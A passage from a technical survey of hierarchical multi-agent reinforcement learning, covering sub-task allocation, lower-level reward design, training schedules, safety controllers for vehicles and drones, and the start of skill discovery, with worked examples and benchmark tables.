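If firefighter 1 scores 2 for the east fire and 1 for the west, the softmax gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the first three firefighters all go east, the east embedding changes three times before firefighter 4's turn. Firefighter 4 might then score 0 for the east and 1 for the west, and would go west with a probability of 73%. The same networks process every agent and every sub-task, so the method still works when fires go out or the team changes size.

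The upper level's learning target for an allocation that lasts N steps is

$$y_t = \sum_{n} r_{t+n} + \gamma\, Q\big(s_{t+N},\, b^*(s_{t+N})\big)$$

where the sum runs over the team's rewards during those N steps, and training moves Q(s_t, b_t) towards y_t. The discount γ applies once per allocation instead of once per step, a simplification of the semi-Markov formula that matters little when N is 3 or 5.

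### When each sub-task can ignore the rest

At the lower level, the agents assigned to sub-task i, written b_i, have a value function of their own:

$$Q_i(s_{b_i}, u_{b_i}; b) = r_i(s_{b_i},u_{b_i}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max Q_i(s'_{b_i}, \cdot\,; b)\big]$$

The local state s_{b_i} contains only the sub-team's agents and the sub-task's objects, and u_{b_i} is the agents' joint action. Masks inside the network hide everything else. Within each sub-team, a mixing network combines the agents' individual scores as in QMIX.

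A local value function is correct only if the whole environment's transition probabilities factor across the sub-tasks:

$$P(s'\mid s,u) = \prod_i P_i^{b}\big(s'_{b_i}\mid s_{b_i},u_{b_i}\big)$$

What happens at each fire depends only on the firefighters there. This independence makes a sub-team's sub-MDP well defined, provided the sub-task's reward is local in the same way. Iqbal and colleagues require the transitions to factor only in the states that the best sub-task policies visit under the current allocation. A firefighter could cross the town and spray the wrong building, but a well-trained one would not, so this does not violate the condition. Early in training, while the policies are still poor, the condition is not guaranteed to hold.

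### Testing ALMA

In SaveTheCity, the full version of the firefighting game, two to five agents start in the middle of a 16-by-16 grid, which has one more building than agents. The team succeeds if no building burns down. With five agents and six buildings, the allocator has 6⁵ = 7,776 options. Firefighters are best at putting out fires, and builders are best at repairing damage. Generalists move twice as fast, stop a burning building from getting worse, and help the other agents with their weaker tasks. The allocator gets no description of these abilities and has to learn them from rewards.

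The StarCraft tasks extend the usual SMAC battles. Between three and eight units defend a base against two or three enemy armies, which attack and retreat independently. The team has to defeat every army without letting any enemy into the base. Iqbal and colleagues used two pools of unit types. One has Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and Zealots, which fight at close range. The other has Marines and Marauders, plus Medivacs, which can heal. The learning team has one unit fewer than the enemy in half of the settings and equal forces in the rest.

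Iqbal and colleagues compared ALMA with flat methods based on QMIX and with COPA, a hierarchical method in which a central coach sends messages to the agents as often as ALMA reallocates them. In SaveTheCity, neither the flat approach nor COPA learned a reasonable policy in the available training time. In StarCraft, ALMA did best in three of the four settings. When its team of Stalkers and Zealots had one unit fewer than the enemy, ALMA was well ahead of the next-best methods, which won about 20% of battles. In the fourth setting, where both sides had equal forces of Marines, Marauders and Medivacs, the best methods all won around 75%. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that dividing the team well matters most when it is outnumbered.

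In one sample battle, the trained allocator sent most units against one army to concentrate their fire, and one Zealot against each of the other armies to keep them out of the base. When one of these Zealots died around step 40, the allocator sent a Stalker to replace it, then moved most of the other units over once they had beaten the first army.

#### Is the learned allocator better than a simple rule?

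Iqbal and colleagues tested ALMA's learned allocation by replacing the upper level with hand-written rules and training only the lower level. In SaveTheCity, the rule sent each agent to the nearest building where its abilities were most useful. Agents trained with this rule learned faster than ALMA at first, because a fixed rule gives the lower level a stable problem, but their success rate levelled off below ALMA's. In StarCraft, one rule matched unit types so that each battle was fair, and the other did the same but considered only the armies that were attacking at the time. In some settings one of the rules came close to ALMA, but which one varied, and neither beat it. The agents trained under these rules had the same masks as ALMA's, so the difference comes from the allocation.

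Agents also did much worse without the masks, even though they could then see the whole environment. Like the state abstraction in MAXQ, masking simplifies what an agent has to learn, and it lets the agent reuse what it learned at one fire when it fights another.

#### Moving the armies together

During training, the enemy armies started as far apart as possible around the base, which roughly satisfies the factoring condition. In a test with Stalkers and Zealots and one unit fewer, Iqbal and colleagues started the armies closer and closer together, without further training. Units assigned to one army could then come under fire from another or bump into teammates who were fighting it. The flat method got steadily worse as the starting distance shrank. ALMA's performance held steady and improved slightly at medium distances, probably because units had less ground to cover when they switched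 armies. It dropped only when the armies nearly merged. The condition therefore does not have to hold exactly, at least in this game.

#### Swapping the lower level

In the same setting, Iqbal and colleagues paired the lower-level policies trained under a hand-written rule with ALMA's learned allocator, again with no further training, and the policies became four times as effective as they had been under the rule. ALMA's own lower-level policies did better still, which Iqbal and colleagues attribute to training both levels together.

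Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Allocation-Action Learning with Dynamic Heterogeneous Graph in Multi-Task Games*, tested ALMA on larger versions of SaveTheCity with 7, 20 and 40 agents. All methods did worse as the team grew. In the largest version, success rates dropped by about 25% for ALMA, between 35% and 48% for three other hierarchical methods, and 18% for Li and colleagues' own method.

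ALMA did much worse in a simulated football match, where Li and colleagues defined sub-tasks such as defending the left side or attacking the penalty area. Its win rate was about 40% lower than that of their own method, which gives each player information about teammates in other sub-tasks. They attribute the gap to ALMA's focus on cooperation within a sub-task. A gap in this direction is expected because transitions in football do not factor by sub-task, since a pass from the left wing to the penalty area changes both sub-tasks at once. Its exact size deserves some caution, though, because Li and colleagues were comparing ALMA with their own method.

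### Learning to match robots to places

In navigation tasks, each agent usually has to reach a different place, so the one-to-one matching problem returns. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Graph-Enhanced Commander-Executor for Multi-Agent Navigation*, trained an upper-level "commander" for this problem in a system called MAGE-X. At the start of each episode, the commander receives the positions of all agents and targets and gives each agent one target for the whole episode. A lower-level "executor" then steers each agent there while avoiding collisions. The commander's reward compares the total distance of its assignment, C_c, with that of the Hungarian algorithm, C_h:

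$$R_c = 1 - \frac{C_c}{C_h}$$

For the two fire engines, the greedy assignment would earn 1 − 10/4 = −1.5 and the best one would earn 0. No assignment can earn more, because the Hungarian algorithm is exact. Yang and colleagues justify the commander by describing that algorithm as approximate and too slow, but it is neither for teams of this size. At best, the commander can reproduce an assignment that its training procedure already computes.

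In a two-dimensional world, MAGE-X reached 100% of the targets with 5, 20 and 50 agents, while MAPPO, a non-hierarchical method, reached 82%, 50% and 13%. A classical path planner for several robots matched MAGE-X with 5 agents but fell to 77% with 50. In a more realistic simulator, where drones crash if they collide, MAGE-X reached 95% of the targets with two drones and 79% with four, compared with 83% and 64% for MAPPO.

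Most of the system's lead over MAPPO doesn't depend on the commander choosing targets well. When Yang and colleagues gave each of the 50 agents its own random target, the system still reached 83%. When they kept the commander but replaced the executor with a plain neural network, it reached only 50%. The lead seems to come mostly from giving each agent a distinct target and from an executor that learns which teammates to watch. They did not test the executor with targets from the Hungarian algorithm, which would have shown whether a learned commander adds anything.

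### An allocator that does not know where the goals are

The case for learning is stronger when the costs in the table are unknown. Suppose a resident asks a team of household robots to find a nightstand, a couch shown in a photo and "the plant by the sliding glass door". Nobody can compute the distance to a plant that no robot has seen. *HM3D-M3* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of such requests in photorealistic scans of real buildings. Its 1,000 test episodes each have two to four robots and three to five goals, each given as a category name, a photo or a description. A goal counts as found if a robot declares it while standing within 1 metre of a suitable viewpoint.

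HiGA (hierarchical goal assigner) trains only the upper level and uses an existing navigation policy, unchanged, as the lower level. As the robots explore, they build a shared map. For each goal, HiGA also keeps a heat map of how closely the places seen so far match the goal's name or description. A transformer uses the maps and the robots' positions to score every pair of robot and goal, and the Hungarian algorithm turns the scores into a one-to-one assignment. Robots without a goal explore, and any unassigned goals are left for later. HiGA reassigns the team whenever a robot finds a goal, becomes idle or detects a new candidate.

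The assigner learns by imitation. Its teacher is an oracle that knows where every goal is and computes the assignment with the smallest makespan:

$$d^* = \min_{a}\ \max_{k}\ \ell_k\big(a^{-1}(k)\big)$$

Here a assigns each goal to a robot, a⁻¹(k) is the set of goals that robot k receives, and ℓ_k is the length of robot k's tour if it always goes to the nearest remaining goal. With four robots and five goals there are only 4⁵ = 1,024 assignments, so the oracle can try them all. HiGA first learned to copy the oracle's choices in 100,000 recorded situations. In three further rounds, HiGA made the assignments, and the oracle supplied the choice it would have made in each situation. This procedure, called DAgger, corrects a weakness of plain imitation, which is that a learner's mistakes lead to situations the teacher's examples never covered.

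Ding and colleagues kept the navigation policy fixed and compared four ways of assigning goals:

| Assignment | Goals found |
|---|---|
| Random | 16.8% |
| Rule: match robots to detected candidates by travel cost | 21.6% |
| HiGA, plain imitation | 34.1% |
| HiGA with DAgger | 37.9% |

The hand-written rule can only act once a robot has detected a candidate. The learned assigner uses the heat maps and can send a robot towards a likely room earlier, and Ding and colleagues attribute its 16-point lead to this. Four existing methods that they adapted to the benchmark found between 16% and 27%. One of these did not use the goals and sent each robot to the nearest unexplored area, with a term that kept the robots apart. It found 23.7%, more than the hand-written rule. Its exploration method differed from HiGA's, but the comparison suggests that a poor assignment can be worse than spreading the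 robots out.

The best result on the benchmark, 41.0%, came from LaViRA-M3, also by Ding and colleagues, which assigns no goals. Each robot runs a vision-language model, and the robots share a map, a list of goals and written notes on their progress. When Ding and colleagues replaced the shared list with a fixed goal for each robot, the share of goals found fell to 33.2%, although the robots took slightly more direct routes. Robots with fixed goals no longer claimed other goals they passed, which is how the robots had found most of the objects given as photos or descriptions. HiGA avoids part of this loss because its robots watch for every open goal, whatever their own assignment.

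LaViRA-M3 also had a wider camera. With HiGA's narrower camera, it found only 29.6% of the goals, fewer than HiGA. But HiGA's robots travelled much further for each goal. On a measure that rewards finding goals and penalises long routes, HiGA scored 7.1 and LaViRA-M3 with the narrower camera scored 23.0.

HiGA missed 62.1% of the goals, and better allocation would not fix most of these misses. For 25.7% of all goals, a robot detected something but did not end up close enough to the right object. For 11.9%, all of them given as photos, the image matcher never confirmed the object. Another 16.4% were within 3 metres of a robot that failed to detect them. Only the remaining 8.1% never had a robot come near. These figures come from a single evaluation run per method.

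### When is a central allocator realistic?

ALMA's allocator takes the whole state as input and issues new assignments every few steps. The MAGE-X commander needs every position, but only once per episode. HiGA needs a map that all robots share and keep up to date. Ding and colleagues assume a common coordinate frame, no communication cost and no drift in the robots' estimates of their own positions. These assumptions are reasonable in a video game or in a warehouse with good Wi-Fi and a central computer, but much less so for drones spread over a forest.

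The two fire engines show why the choice is hard to make from local information alone. A should give up the nearby fire X because B is 9 minutes from Y, but A cannot observe B's travel time and has to hear it from B to choose well. With many agents, each one may need information from teammates far outside its radio range.

*MAST* (Owerko, Vatnsdal and colleagues, 2025) studies robots with limited sensing and communication range and no central server. Each robot runs its own copy of one transformer network, which summarises what the robot senses. The robot broadcasts this summary with its position, combines the summaries it receives, weighting them by the senders' relative positions, and chooses a velocity. No robot computes a full assignment. The network learns by imitation in a centralised setting, another case of centralised training with decentralised execution. When the robots had to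 divide up goal positions and travel to them, it outperformed the alternatives tested, including a decentralised Hungarian algorithm. It also still worked with delayed messages and with larger teams than it had trained on.

Team membership can also change if batteries run out or new robots arrive. *Submodular Policy Learning for Distributed Task Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers this case when the team's value is submodular, meaning each extra agent adds less than the one before, as a third hose on a small fire adds less than the second. During training, each active agent evaluates every sub-task open to it while its teammates' sampled choices are held fixed, so it learns how much its own choice adds. After training, it acts without a central allocator.

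### Agents that want different things

In all these methods, the agents serve one team objective. People who work side by side often want partly different things, and then an agent has to decide whether to cooperate at all. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, studied a single learning agent that meets teammates it has never seen before. Each agent receives reward only for its own set of goals, so the problem is no longer a Dec-POMDP. Some goals need two agents, and these always pay more than the goals that one agent can reach alone. The goals worth pursuing are

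$$\mathcal{G}^* = \mathcal{G}^{\text{ego}} \cap \big(\mathcal{G}^{\text{teammates}} \cup \mathcal{G}^{\text{solo}}\big)$$

that is, the agent's own goals, as long as a teammate shares them or one agent can reach them alone. Suppose the agent wants apples and oranges, its teammate wants only apples, and large fruits take two agents to pick. Large apples are worth pursuing, and so are small fruits of both kinds, but large oranges are not. The agent does not know the teammate's goals. It sees only a noisy signal of them.

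An agent can go wrong by pursuing goals that earn it nothing, waiting for help that will not come, or settling for a small reward when a teammate would have helped with a larger one. Taylor-Davies and colleagues' method, GRILL, is hierarchical because they expect the skill of reaching a fruit to be the same for every agent, while the best choice of fruit depends on who else is there. GRILL first learns the skill by imitating recordings of other agents. One network compresses each short stretch of recorded behaviour into a label, and a second learns to reproduce the actions from the label and the observations. The second network becomes the lower-level policy, and the labels become its goals. Reinforcement learning then trains an upper level to choose among the labels.

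Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested GRILL in two grid games with one teammate, over 20 training runs per method. In the simpler game, two agents earn a reward by meeting at a corner that both want, and a lone agent can earn a smaller one in the centre. When the agents shared at least some goals, flat reinforcement learning and two methods that model the teammate did about as well as GRILL. When they shared none, every method did considerably worse, and the flat method went to the right square less than 30% of the time. In the harder game, where agents collect fruit, GRILL earned clearly more than the other methods whether or not the agents' goals overlapped, and more than 90% of the goals it pursued were worthwhile. However, it cooperated too rarely when the agents shared goals, and slightly less often than the methods it beat.

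An agent with a poor signal of its teammate's goals can learn something from the teammate's behaviour. A variant of GRILL also trains the agent to predict the teammate's next action. This raised the average return in the fruit game by 5.5% with a clear signal, 95.2% with a very noisy signal and 142.6% with no signal.

Both games were fully observable and had only two agents. With several teammates, the agent would also have to predict which goal each of them will go to, while they try to predict the agent's goal.

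## How do agents learn to carry out the goals they are given?

Sending firefighter 4 to the west fire is useful only if firefighter 4 can get there and put it out. A goal-conditioned policy learns to do this by trial and error, with a reward that depends on the goal. For each step, the training algorithm records the observation, the goal, the action, the reward and the next observation. Because both goals use the same network, practice at reaching the west door also helps it reach the east door. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the reward.

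### Three rewards for the lower level

The simplest reward is a bonus for reaching the goal. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Subgoal-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, use a bonus that shrinks with time in their method, GMAH:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta\, t/T & \text{if the agent reaches its goal at step } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

T is the maximum length of an episode, and β sets the penalty for being slow. With β = 0.5 and T = 64, reaching the goal at step 10 earns 0.92 and reaching it at step 60 earns 0.53. But an untrained firefighter rarely reaches the door. Stopping one square short earns the same as walking the other way, so it learns nothing from most early episodes.

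Hindsight experience replay lets agents learn from some episodes in which they miss their goal. If a firefighter heading for the west door ends up at a hydrant, the algorithm stores a copy of the episode with the hydrant as the goal and adds the bonus for reaching it. GMAH does the same with a fixed list of goals, by checking whether the agent completed a different goal from the one it was given.

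A distance-based reward rewards the agent at every step according to how close it is to the goal. HIRO, a single-agent method that Nachum and colleagues published in 2018, expresses the goal as a displacement from the current position and updates it as the agent moves, so after one step west, "three squares west" becomes "two squares west". A distance-based reward gives feedback from the start, but it can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. If the fire is two squares away behind a wall and the only door is ten squares in the other direction, every step towards the door lowers the reward, and the firefighter may learn to stand at the wall. Some goals, such as holding a key, have no natural measure of distance.

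The lower level can also learn from the upper level's value estimates. The upper level's critic predicts the return from each situation, and the advantage of a goal is how much better the outcome was than predicted. If the critic predicts 10, and the reward collected plus the value of the new situation comes to 12, the advantage is +2, which is split equally among the steps taken under that goal. The designer doesn't have to define success for each goal, and the lower level works towards the team's real task. But the advantages are unreliable early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate, and steps that didn't help get the same reward as those that did. The reward is also only loosely tied to the goal. A firefighter who ignores an order to go west and puts out the east fire can still earn a positive advantage.

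The last two kinds can be mixed. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, train simulated vehicles with

$$\tilde r = \lambda\,\frac{A}{n} + (1-\lambda)\, r$$

where A is the upper level's advantage, n the number of agents, and r a local reward that penalises harsh steering and deviations from the target speed, the target heading and the centre of the lane. The weight λ balances the team's result against doing the manoeuvre properly. Methods that discover their own skills use yet another reward, based on mutual information.

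Each of these rewards fails if the upper level sets goals that are out of reach. If goals last five steps and the fire is twelve steps away, the agent never earns the bonus. HRAC, a successor to HIRO, therefore restricts the upper level to goals within a set number of steps of the agent. GMAH lets the upper level choose only from a list written by the designer, and each goal lasts until the agent completes it or a time limit runs out. These goals are meaningful, but the designer has to analyse the task to write the list.

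### Why the two levels disturb each other

From the upper level's point of view, the lower-level policy π_L is part of the environment. If goals last N steps, the upper level's transition probabilities are

$$P_{\text{high}}(s' \mid s, g) = \Pr(s_{t+N} = s' \mid s_t = s,\ g,\ \pi_L)$$

and they change whenever π_L does. Suppose that early in training two firefighters sent east put out the fire 10% of the time, and that after practice they succeed 90% of the time. If the allocator's stored experience contains equal numbers of old and new attempts, it estimates a success rate of 50%. An alternative that has always worked 60% of the time then looks better, and the allocator keeps choosing it.

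HIRO corrects its old records to match the lower level's current behaviour. If the upper level once asked for three squares west and the lower level, then poorly trained, moved only one, HIRO replaces the recorded goal with one that would make the current lower level act the same way, perhaps "one square west". Policy-gradient methods such as PPO have less trouble with outdated records because they discard data after each round of updates, although the upper level still has to adapt as the lower level changes.

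The upper level also disturbs the lower level's learning. The lower level practises whatever goals the upper level currently sets, so when the allocator starts to favour different goals, the firefighters train on different goals. In a team, teammates' policies are also changing.

### Lower level first, alternating or joint

Training the lower level first keeps the results of each goal stable while the upper level learns. GMAH does this in three stages. In the first, each agent gets a random goal from the list at the start of every episode and keeps it for that episode while the lower level learns. In the second, once the lower level has converged, the upper level learns to choose goals. In the third, a mixing network like QMIX's combines the agents' scores for their goals into one team value, and the upper level is fine-tuned with the team's reward.

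The upper level can also replace a goal before the agent completes it. A small network compresses each observation into a short vector. If consecutive vectors differ sharply, the algorithm checks whether the upper level's preferences among goals have also changed, and if so it draws a new goal. Xu and colleagues tested this with a single agent that had to find a box in one of two rooms joined by a locked door. In one test, the agent without early replacement saw the box on its way to the key, but still picked up the key, opened the door, searched the other room and came back. With early replacement, the agent went straight to the box.

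The team test had three robots and ten pieces of rubbish on a 10-by-10 grid, with penalties for collisions. MAPPO's robots learned to avoid the penalties by hardly moving, so they collected almost nothing, while GMAH's robots covered much more of the grid and delivered rubbish to the recycling station. GMAH's lower level was still weak, needing about 30 steps to complete a goal on a grid that takes 18 moves, plus turns, to cross from corner to corner. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the other robots making the environment unstable and partly to one network having to learn a separate behaviour for each goal. Training the upper level can't fix these faults, because the lower level has stopped learning by then.

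In an alternating schedule, one level trains while the other stays fixed, and then they swap. Each level faces a stable problem while it trains and can still adapt to the other, but each batch of experience trains only one level, and every swap changes the problem. Joint training updates both levels from the same experience. This uses data most efficiently, but neither level faces a stable problem, so most theoretical guarantees are lost.

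Joint training seems to do little harm in practice. Ahmad and colleagues write that the two problems should in principle be solved in sequence, but that updating both levels in turn from the same data worked about as well in their experiments. ALMA's lower-level policies also did better when they trained with its allocator than when they had trained with a different upper level.

### Managers and workers

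In feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1992, managers set tasks for sub-managers, who set tasks for workers. A worker earns reward for carrying out its manager's order, even if the order was bad, and only the top manager learns directly from the environment's reward. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) applies this to teams in which one manager agent sends goals to several workers that act at the same time. Given a suitable set of goals, this method scaled better to larger teams than methods in which all agents share one reward.

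Suitable goals, and a reward for reaching each one, can be hard to write. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025) replaces these hand-written rewards with advantages. HiMPPO is the version of the method that trains with PPO.

#### How HiMPPO chooses actions

In the three-level version, each robot is a worker, and the managers are parts of the network rather than robots. Each sub-manager covers one region of the map, and a single manager sits above all of them. When a robot crosses into another region, it gets a new sub-manager, so the graph linking the levels changes during an episode.

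Information first travels up this graph. Each worker turns its observation into a vector, each sub-manager combines the vectors of its workers, and the manager combines those of the sub-managers. Robots within observation range also exchange messages with one another, as do all the sub-managers. In each round of messages, node i updates its vector h_i with

$$h_i' = U\Big(h_i,\ \operatorname{mean}_{j}\, M(h_i, h_j)\Big)$$

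where j runs over its neighbours, and M and U are small learned networks that write a message and absorb the incoming ones.

The manager then sends each sub-manager a goal every Kα steps, and each sub-manager sends one to each of its workers every α steps. With K = 2 and α = 5, these intervals are ten and five steps. Each worker chooses its action from its current goal, its own vector and the information it received from its neighbours. The goals are lists of numbers whose meaning is learned during training.

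#### How HiMPPO passes rewards down

The manager's reward for a goal is the average environment reward of the robots in that region over the goal's Kα steps. The lower levels get

$$r_{\text{sub-manager}} = \frac{A_{\text{manager}}}{K} + \sum_{k=0}^{\alpha-1} \bar r_{t+k}, \qquad r_{\text{worker}} = \frac{A_{\text{sub-manager}}}{\alpha}$$

where A is the advantage of the level above and r̄ is the environment reward of the robot that received the goal.

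Suppose a region has two robots, which collect 6 and 4 points in ten steps. The manager's reward is the average, 5. If its critic's value estimate falls from 12 to 8 over those steps, the advantage is 5 + 8 − 12 = 1, ignoring discounting. The sub-manager receives half of this, 0.5, for each of its two rounds of goals. If the first robot collected 4 points in the first five steps, the sub-manager's reward for that robot's first goal is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. If the sub-manager's critic estimates a value of 10 before and 6.5 after, its advantage is also 1. The robot's policy receives a fifth of this advantage, 0.2, at each of the five steps, rather than the 4 points themselves.

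Marzi and colleagues prove that maximising these rewards also maximises the robots' own environment reward. The proof assumes that only one level learns at a time, that the robots are interchangeable, that discounting is weak and that goals are short. In the experiments all levels learn at once, so the proof does not cover the instability between them.

#### Results

In a foraging game with ten agents, an agent that finds food can eat it for an immediate reward or deliver it, which earns nothing immediately but prolongs the episode for everyone. HiMPPO, which used a single manager in this game, learned to deliver food on the hardest setting, while all the baselines learned to eat it. The baselines included MAPPO, its variant without a shared critic (IPPO), a flat method with messages between neighbours, and two methods that use a hierarchical network but train a single policy on the environment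 reward.

In a second task, robots explore a map and earn points for each cell they are first to visit. HiMPPO's advantage here grew with the number of robots. Marzi and colleagues also changed the workers' reward in both tasks and measured the average return:

| Workers' reward | Foraging, easy | Foraging, hard | Exploring, 3 robots | Exploring, 7 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage only (HiMPPO) | 1467 | 1168 | 66 | 121 |
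| Advantage plus environment reward | 1682 | 381 | 68 | 117 |
| Environment reward only | 565 | 375 | 73 | 117 |

Hiding the environment reward from the workers made a large difference in the hard foraging game, where pursuing the immediate reward leads them away from the better plan. It made almost no difference in exploration, where the structure of the hierarchy mattered more. With seven robots, the return fell from 121 to 82 when each robot kept its first sub-manager for the whole episode, and to 96 with a single manager and no sub-managers.

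On SMACv2, the StarCraft benchmark with random teams, IPPO and MAPPO did best, and HiMPPO outperformed only the other graph-based methods. Marzi and colleagues point out that each unit already observes its allies' features, so messages add little. All units also receive the same reward, which makes it hard for the manager to tell which goal helped. Another drawback of HiMPPO is that the team has to keep exchanging messages after training.

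### When agents finish at different times

HiMPPO and ALMA assign goals on a fixed schedule shared by all agents. If firefighter 1 completes a goal in 3 steps and firefighter 2 needs 12, a shared schedule will cut one short or leave the other idle. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish three ways to end joint decisions when agents' goals take different lengths of time. All agents can choose again as soon as one finishes, which interrupts firefighter 2 after 3 steps. They can wait until everyone has finished, which leaves firefighter 1 idle for 9 steps. Or firefighter 1 can choose a new goal at once while firefighter 2 carries on. Ahmad and colleagues use this last, asynchronous scheme.

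Amato, Konidaris and Kaelbling formalized asynchronous action in teams in 2014 by adding macro-actions to the Dec-POMDP. A macro-action is an option that one agent can start, run and end using only its own history of observations. No agent needs to know when the others finish, so the team can act without a central clock.

Learning becomes harder because the agents no longer make decisions at the same time. Xiao, Hoffman and Amato adapted deep Q-learning to macro-actions in 2019 by storing one record per macro-action for each agent. Each record contains the observation at the start, the discounted reward over the macro-action's duration and the observation at the end. If the team earns a point at step 8, that point counts in firefighter 2's record for steps 0 to 12 and in the record of the macro-action firefighter 1 started after step 3.

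A central learner must also account for unfinished macro-actions. If only firefighter 1 has just finished, the other three are still committed to theirs, so only 2 of the 16 joint choices are possible. A learning target that used the best of all 16 would count switches that the team cannot make at that moment. Xiao and colleagues therefore restrict the maximum to joint choices that leave the unfinished macro-actions in place.

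### Lower levels with a safety guarantee

Penalties discourage collisions but do not rule them out, especially early in training. Some methods instead build the safety rule into the lower level, so that the agent corrects an unsafe action before taking it.

#### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function b is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

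$$\dot b(s,a) + \alpha(b(s)) \ge 0$$

where ḃ is the rate at which b changes under action a, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Suppose b is the distance from a vehicle to a wall in metres and α(b) = 0.5b. At 10 metres the vehicle may approach at up to 5 metres per second, at 2 metres at up to 1, and at the wall not at all. If it starts safe and always obeys the rule, it stays safe.

In HMARL-CBF, an upper-level policy chooses one of five skills for each vehicle: cruise, speed up, slow down, change lane left, or change lane right. At every step, the lower level solves an optimisation problem to find the action that minimises an objective while meeting all the barrier conditions. It also steers the vehicle towards the skill's target speed or heading, but relaxes this condition if it conflicts with safety. Training adjusts the objective and how cautious the barriers are, but it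 cannot remove the barriers.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the method in five simulated traffic scenarios with 15 to 40 vehicles. A vehicle succeeds if it reaches its destination without crashing or leaving the road:

| Scenario | Best baseline | Random skills | HMARL-CBF | HMARL-CBF, more vehicles than in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 48% | 94% | 99% | 98% (20 instead of 15) |
| Intersection | 73% | 86% | 97% | 94% (40 instead of 30) |
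| Roundabout | 85% | 68% | 99% | 98% (40 instead of 30) |
| Bottleneck | 75% | 65% | 99% | 98% (30 instead of 25) |
| Tollgate | 11% | 91% | 99% | 99% (45 instead of 40) |

The "random skills" column shows results when each vehicle picks its skills at random and the lower level is unchanged. This version still beats the best baseline in three scenarios, so much of the gain comes from the safe controller and the vehicle model inside it, which the baselines lack. The learned upper level matters most in the roundabout and the bottleneck. Without the barriers, the success rate fell to 14% at the intersection and to zero in the other scenarios.

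The guarantee assumes that the vehicle model is accurate and that some safe action always exists. The barriers use a simplified model of steering, while the simulator runs a full physics engine. When Ahmad and colleagues narrowed the lanes from 3.5 to 3.25 metres, success at the intersection fell from 97% to 90%. Some vehicles got stuck while changing lanes, and others hit the edge of the road, which the barriers are supposed to prevent.

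#### Constraint manifolds

Solving an optimisation problem for every vehicle at every step makes training slow. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, use a closed formula instead. Their method, HMM, writes each safety rule as h(s) ≤ 0 and adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0, which measures the remaining margin:

$$h(s) + \mu = 0$$

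The combinations of state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold, and every point on it is safe. The controller computes a simple action that heads straight for the goal, then keeps only the part of the motion that runs along the surface. If an obstacle is very close, this removes movement towards it and leaves sideways movement. Further terms cancel the agent's existing drift and pull it back if rounding errors push it off the surface. The safety distance includes the distance an agent needs to brake, so it grows with the square of the closing speed.

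The upper level learns with MAPPO and gives each agent a nearby target position every eight steps. The lower level has no learnable parameters, so the upper level's transition probabilities, P_high, never change and old upper-level data stay valid. Guo and colleagues describe the remaining problem as stationary, which is true for the team as a whole, but each agent's upper-level policy still has to adapt to teammates that are also learning.

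Guo and colleagues tested HMM on six navigation tasks with three agents. They compared it with a controller that heads straight for a fixed goal, and with the same controller plus the safety correction. The success rate counts agents that stay safe and reach their goals:

| Task | Straight to the goal | With safety correction | With learned upper level (HMM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 32% | 49% | 87% |
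| Form a line | 33% | 48% | 86% |
| Reach fixed targets | 60% | 71% | 72% |
| Reach fixed targets, bicycle steering | 59% | 55% | 65% |
| Drones, simple dynamics | 40% | 43% | 94% |
| Drones, realistic dynamics | 74% | 95% | 99% |

With the safety correction alone, at least 96.9% of agents stayed safe in every task, but many got stuck behind one another. The learned upper level added more than 35 percentage points on tasks where agents had to spread out or form a line. On tasks where each ground agent had its own fixed target, it added only one point, or ten with bicycle steering.

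In tests with up to 21 agents or obstacles on a map of the same size, HMM's safety rate stayed close to 100% without further training, while the learned baselines became much less safe. HMM also had the highest success rate on most tasks. It took about 9.4 hours to train, compared with an estimated 136.8 hours for a controller based on barrier functions. Guo and colleagues compared these two kinds of controller only on speed, so their results do not show which one gets more agents to their goals.

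A small share of agents, fewer than 2%, still broke a safety rule. The proof applies to continuous time, but the simulator moves in steps. Each agent watches only its three nearest neighbours, so one further away can become dangerous before the controller takes it into account. In two dimensions, an agent can satisfy at most two active safety rules exactly, and it may face more in a crowd. Agents also estimate their neighbours' states from local observations, which adds small errors. Guo and colleagues note that the method does not suit tasks that need physical contact, such as carrying an object together. The fixed lower level can only steer to a position, so any other behaviour would require a new controller.

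## Can a team discover its own sub-tasks?

In most of the methods described so far, a designer lists the goals, such as the two burning buildings, or the environment supplies them. If nobody can write such a list, the team must either discover its sub-tasks during training or extract skills from recorded data. Discovery methods start with a few labels that have no meaning at first, and training attaches a behaviour to each. Some methods reward agents for behaving in recognisably different ways under different labels. Others sort the actions or the agents into groups.

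### A reward for recognisable behaviour

Suppose each firefighter's policy takes a label z, a number from 1 to 4, as an extra input. If label 1 always leads to the west door and label 2 to the east door, an observer can tell the two apart by watching where the firefighter goes. If the policy ignores its label, the observer can only guess, and will be right a quarter of the time. Many skill-discovery methods therefore reward the agent for the mutual information between the label and the states it visits:

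$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

H(Z) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the observer is before seeing the states, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With four equally likely labels, H(Z) is ln 4, or about 1.39. The mutual information is 0 if the policy ignores the label and about 1.39 if the observer can always identify the label from the states.

An exact calculation needs p(z|s), the true probability of each label given a state, which depends on everything the policy does. A second network, the discriminator, instead learns an approximation q(z|s) from recorded pairs of labels and states. Replacing p with q gives a lower bound:

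$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z\mid s) - \ln p(z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(z\mid s) - \ln p(z)\big]$$

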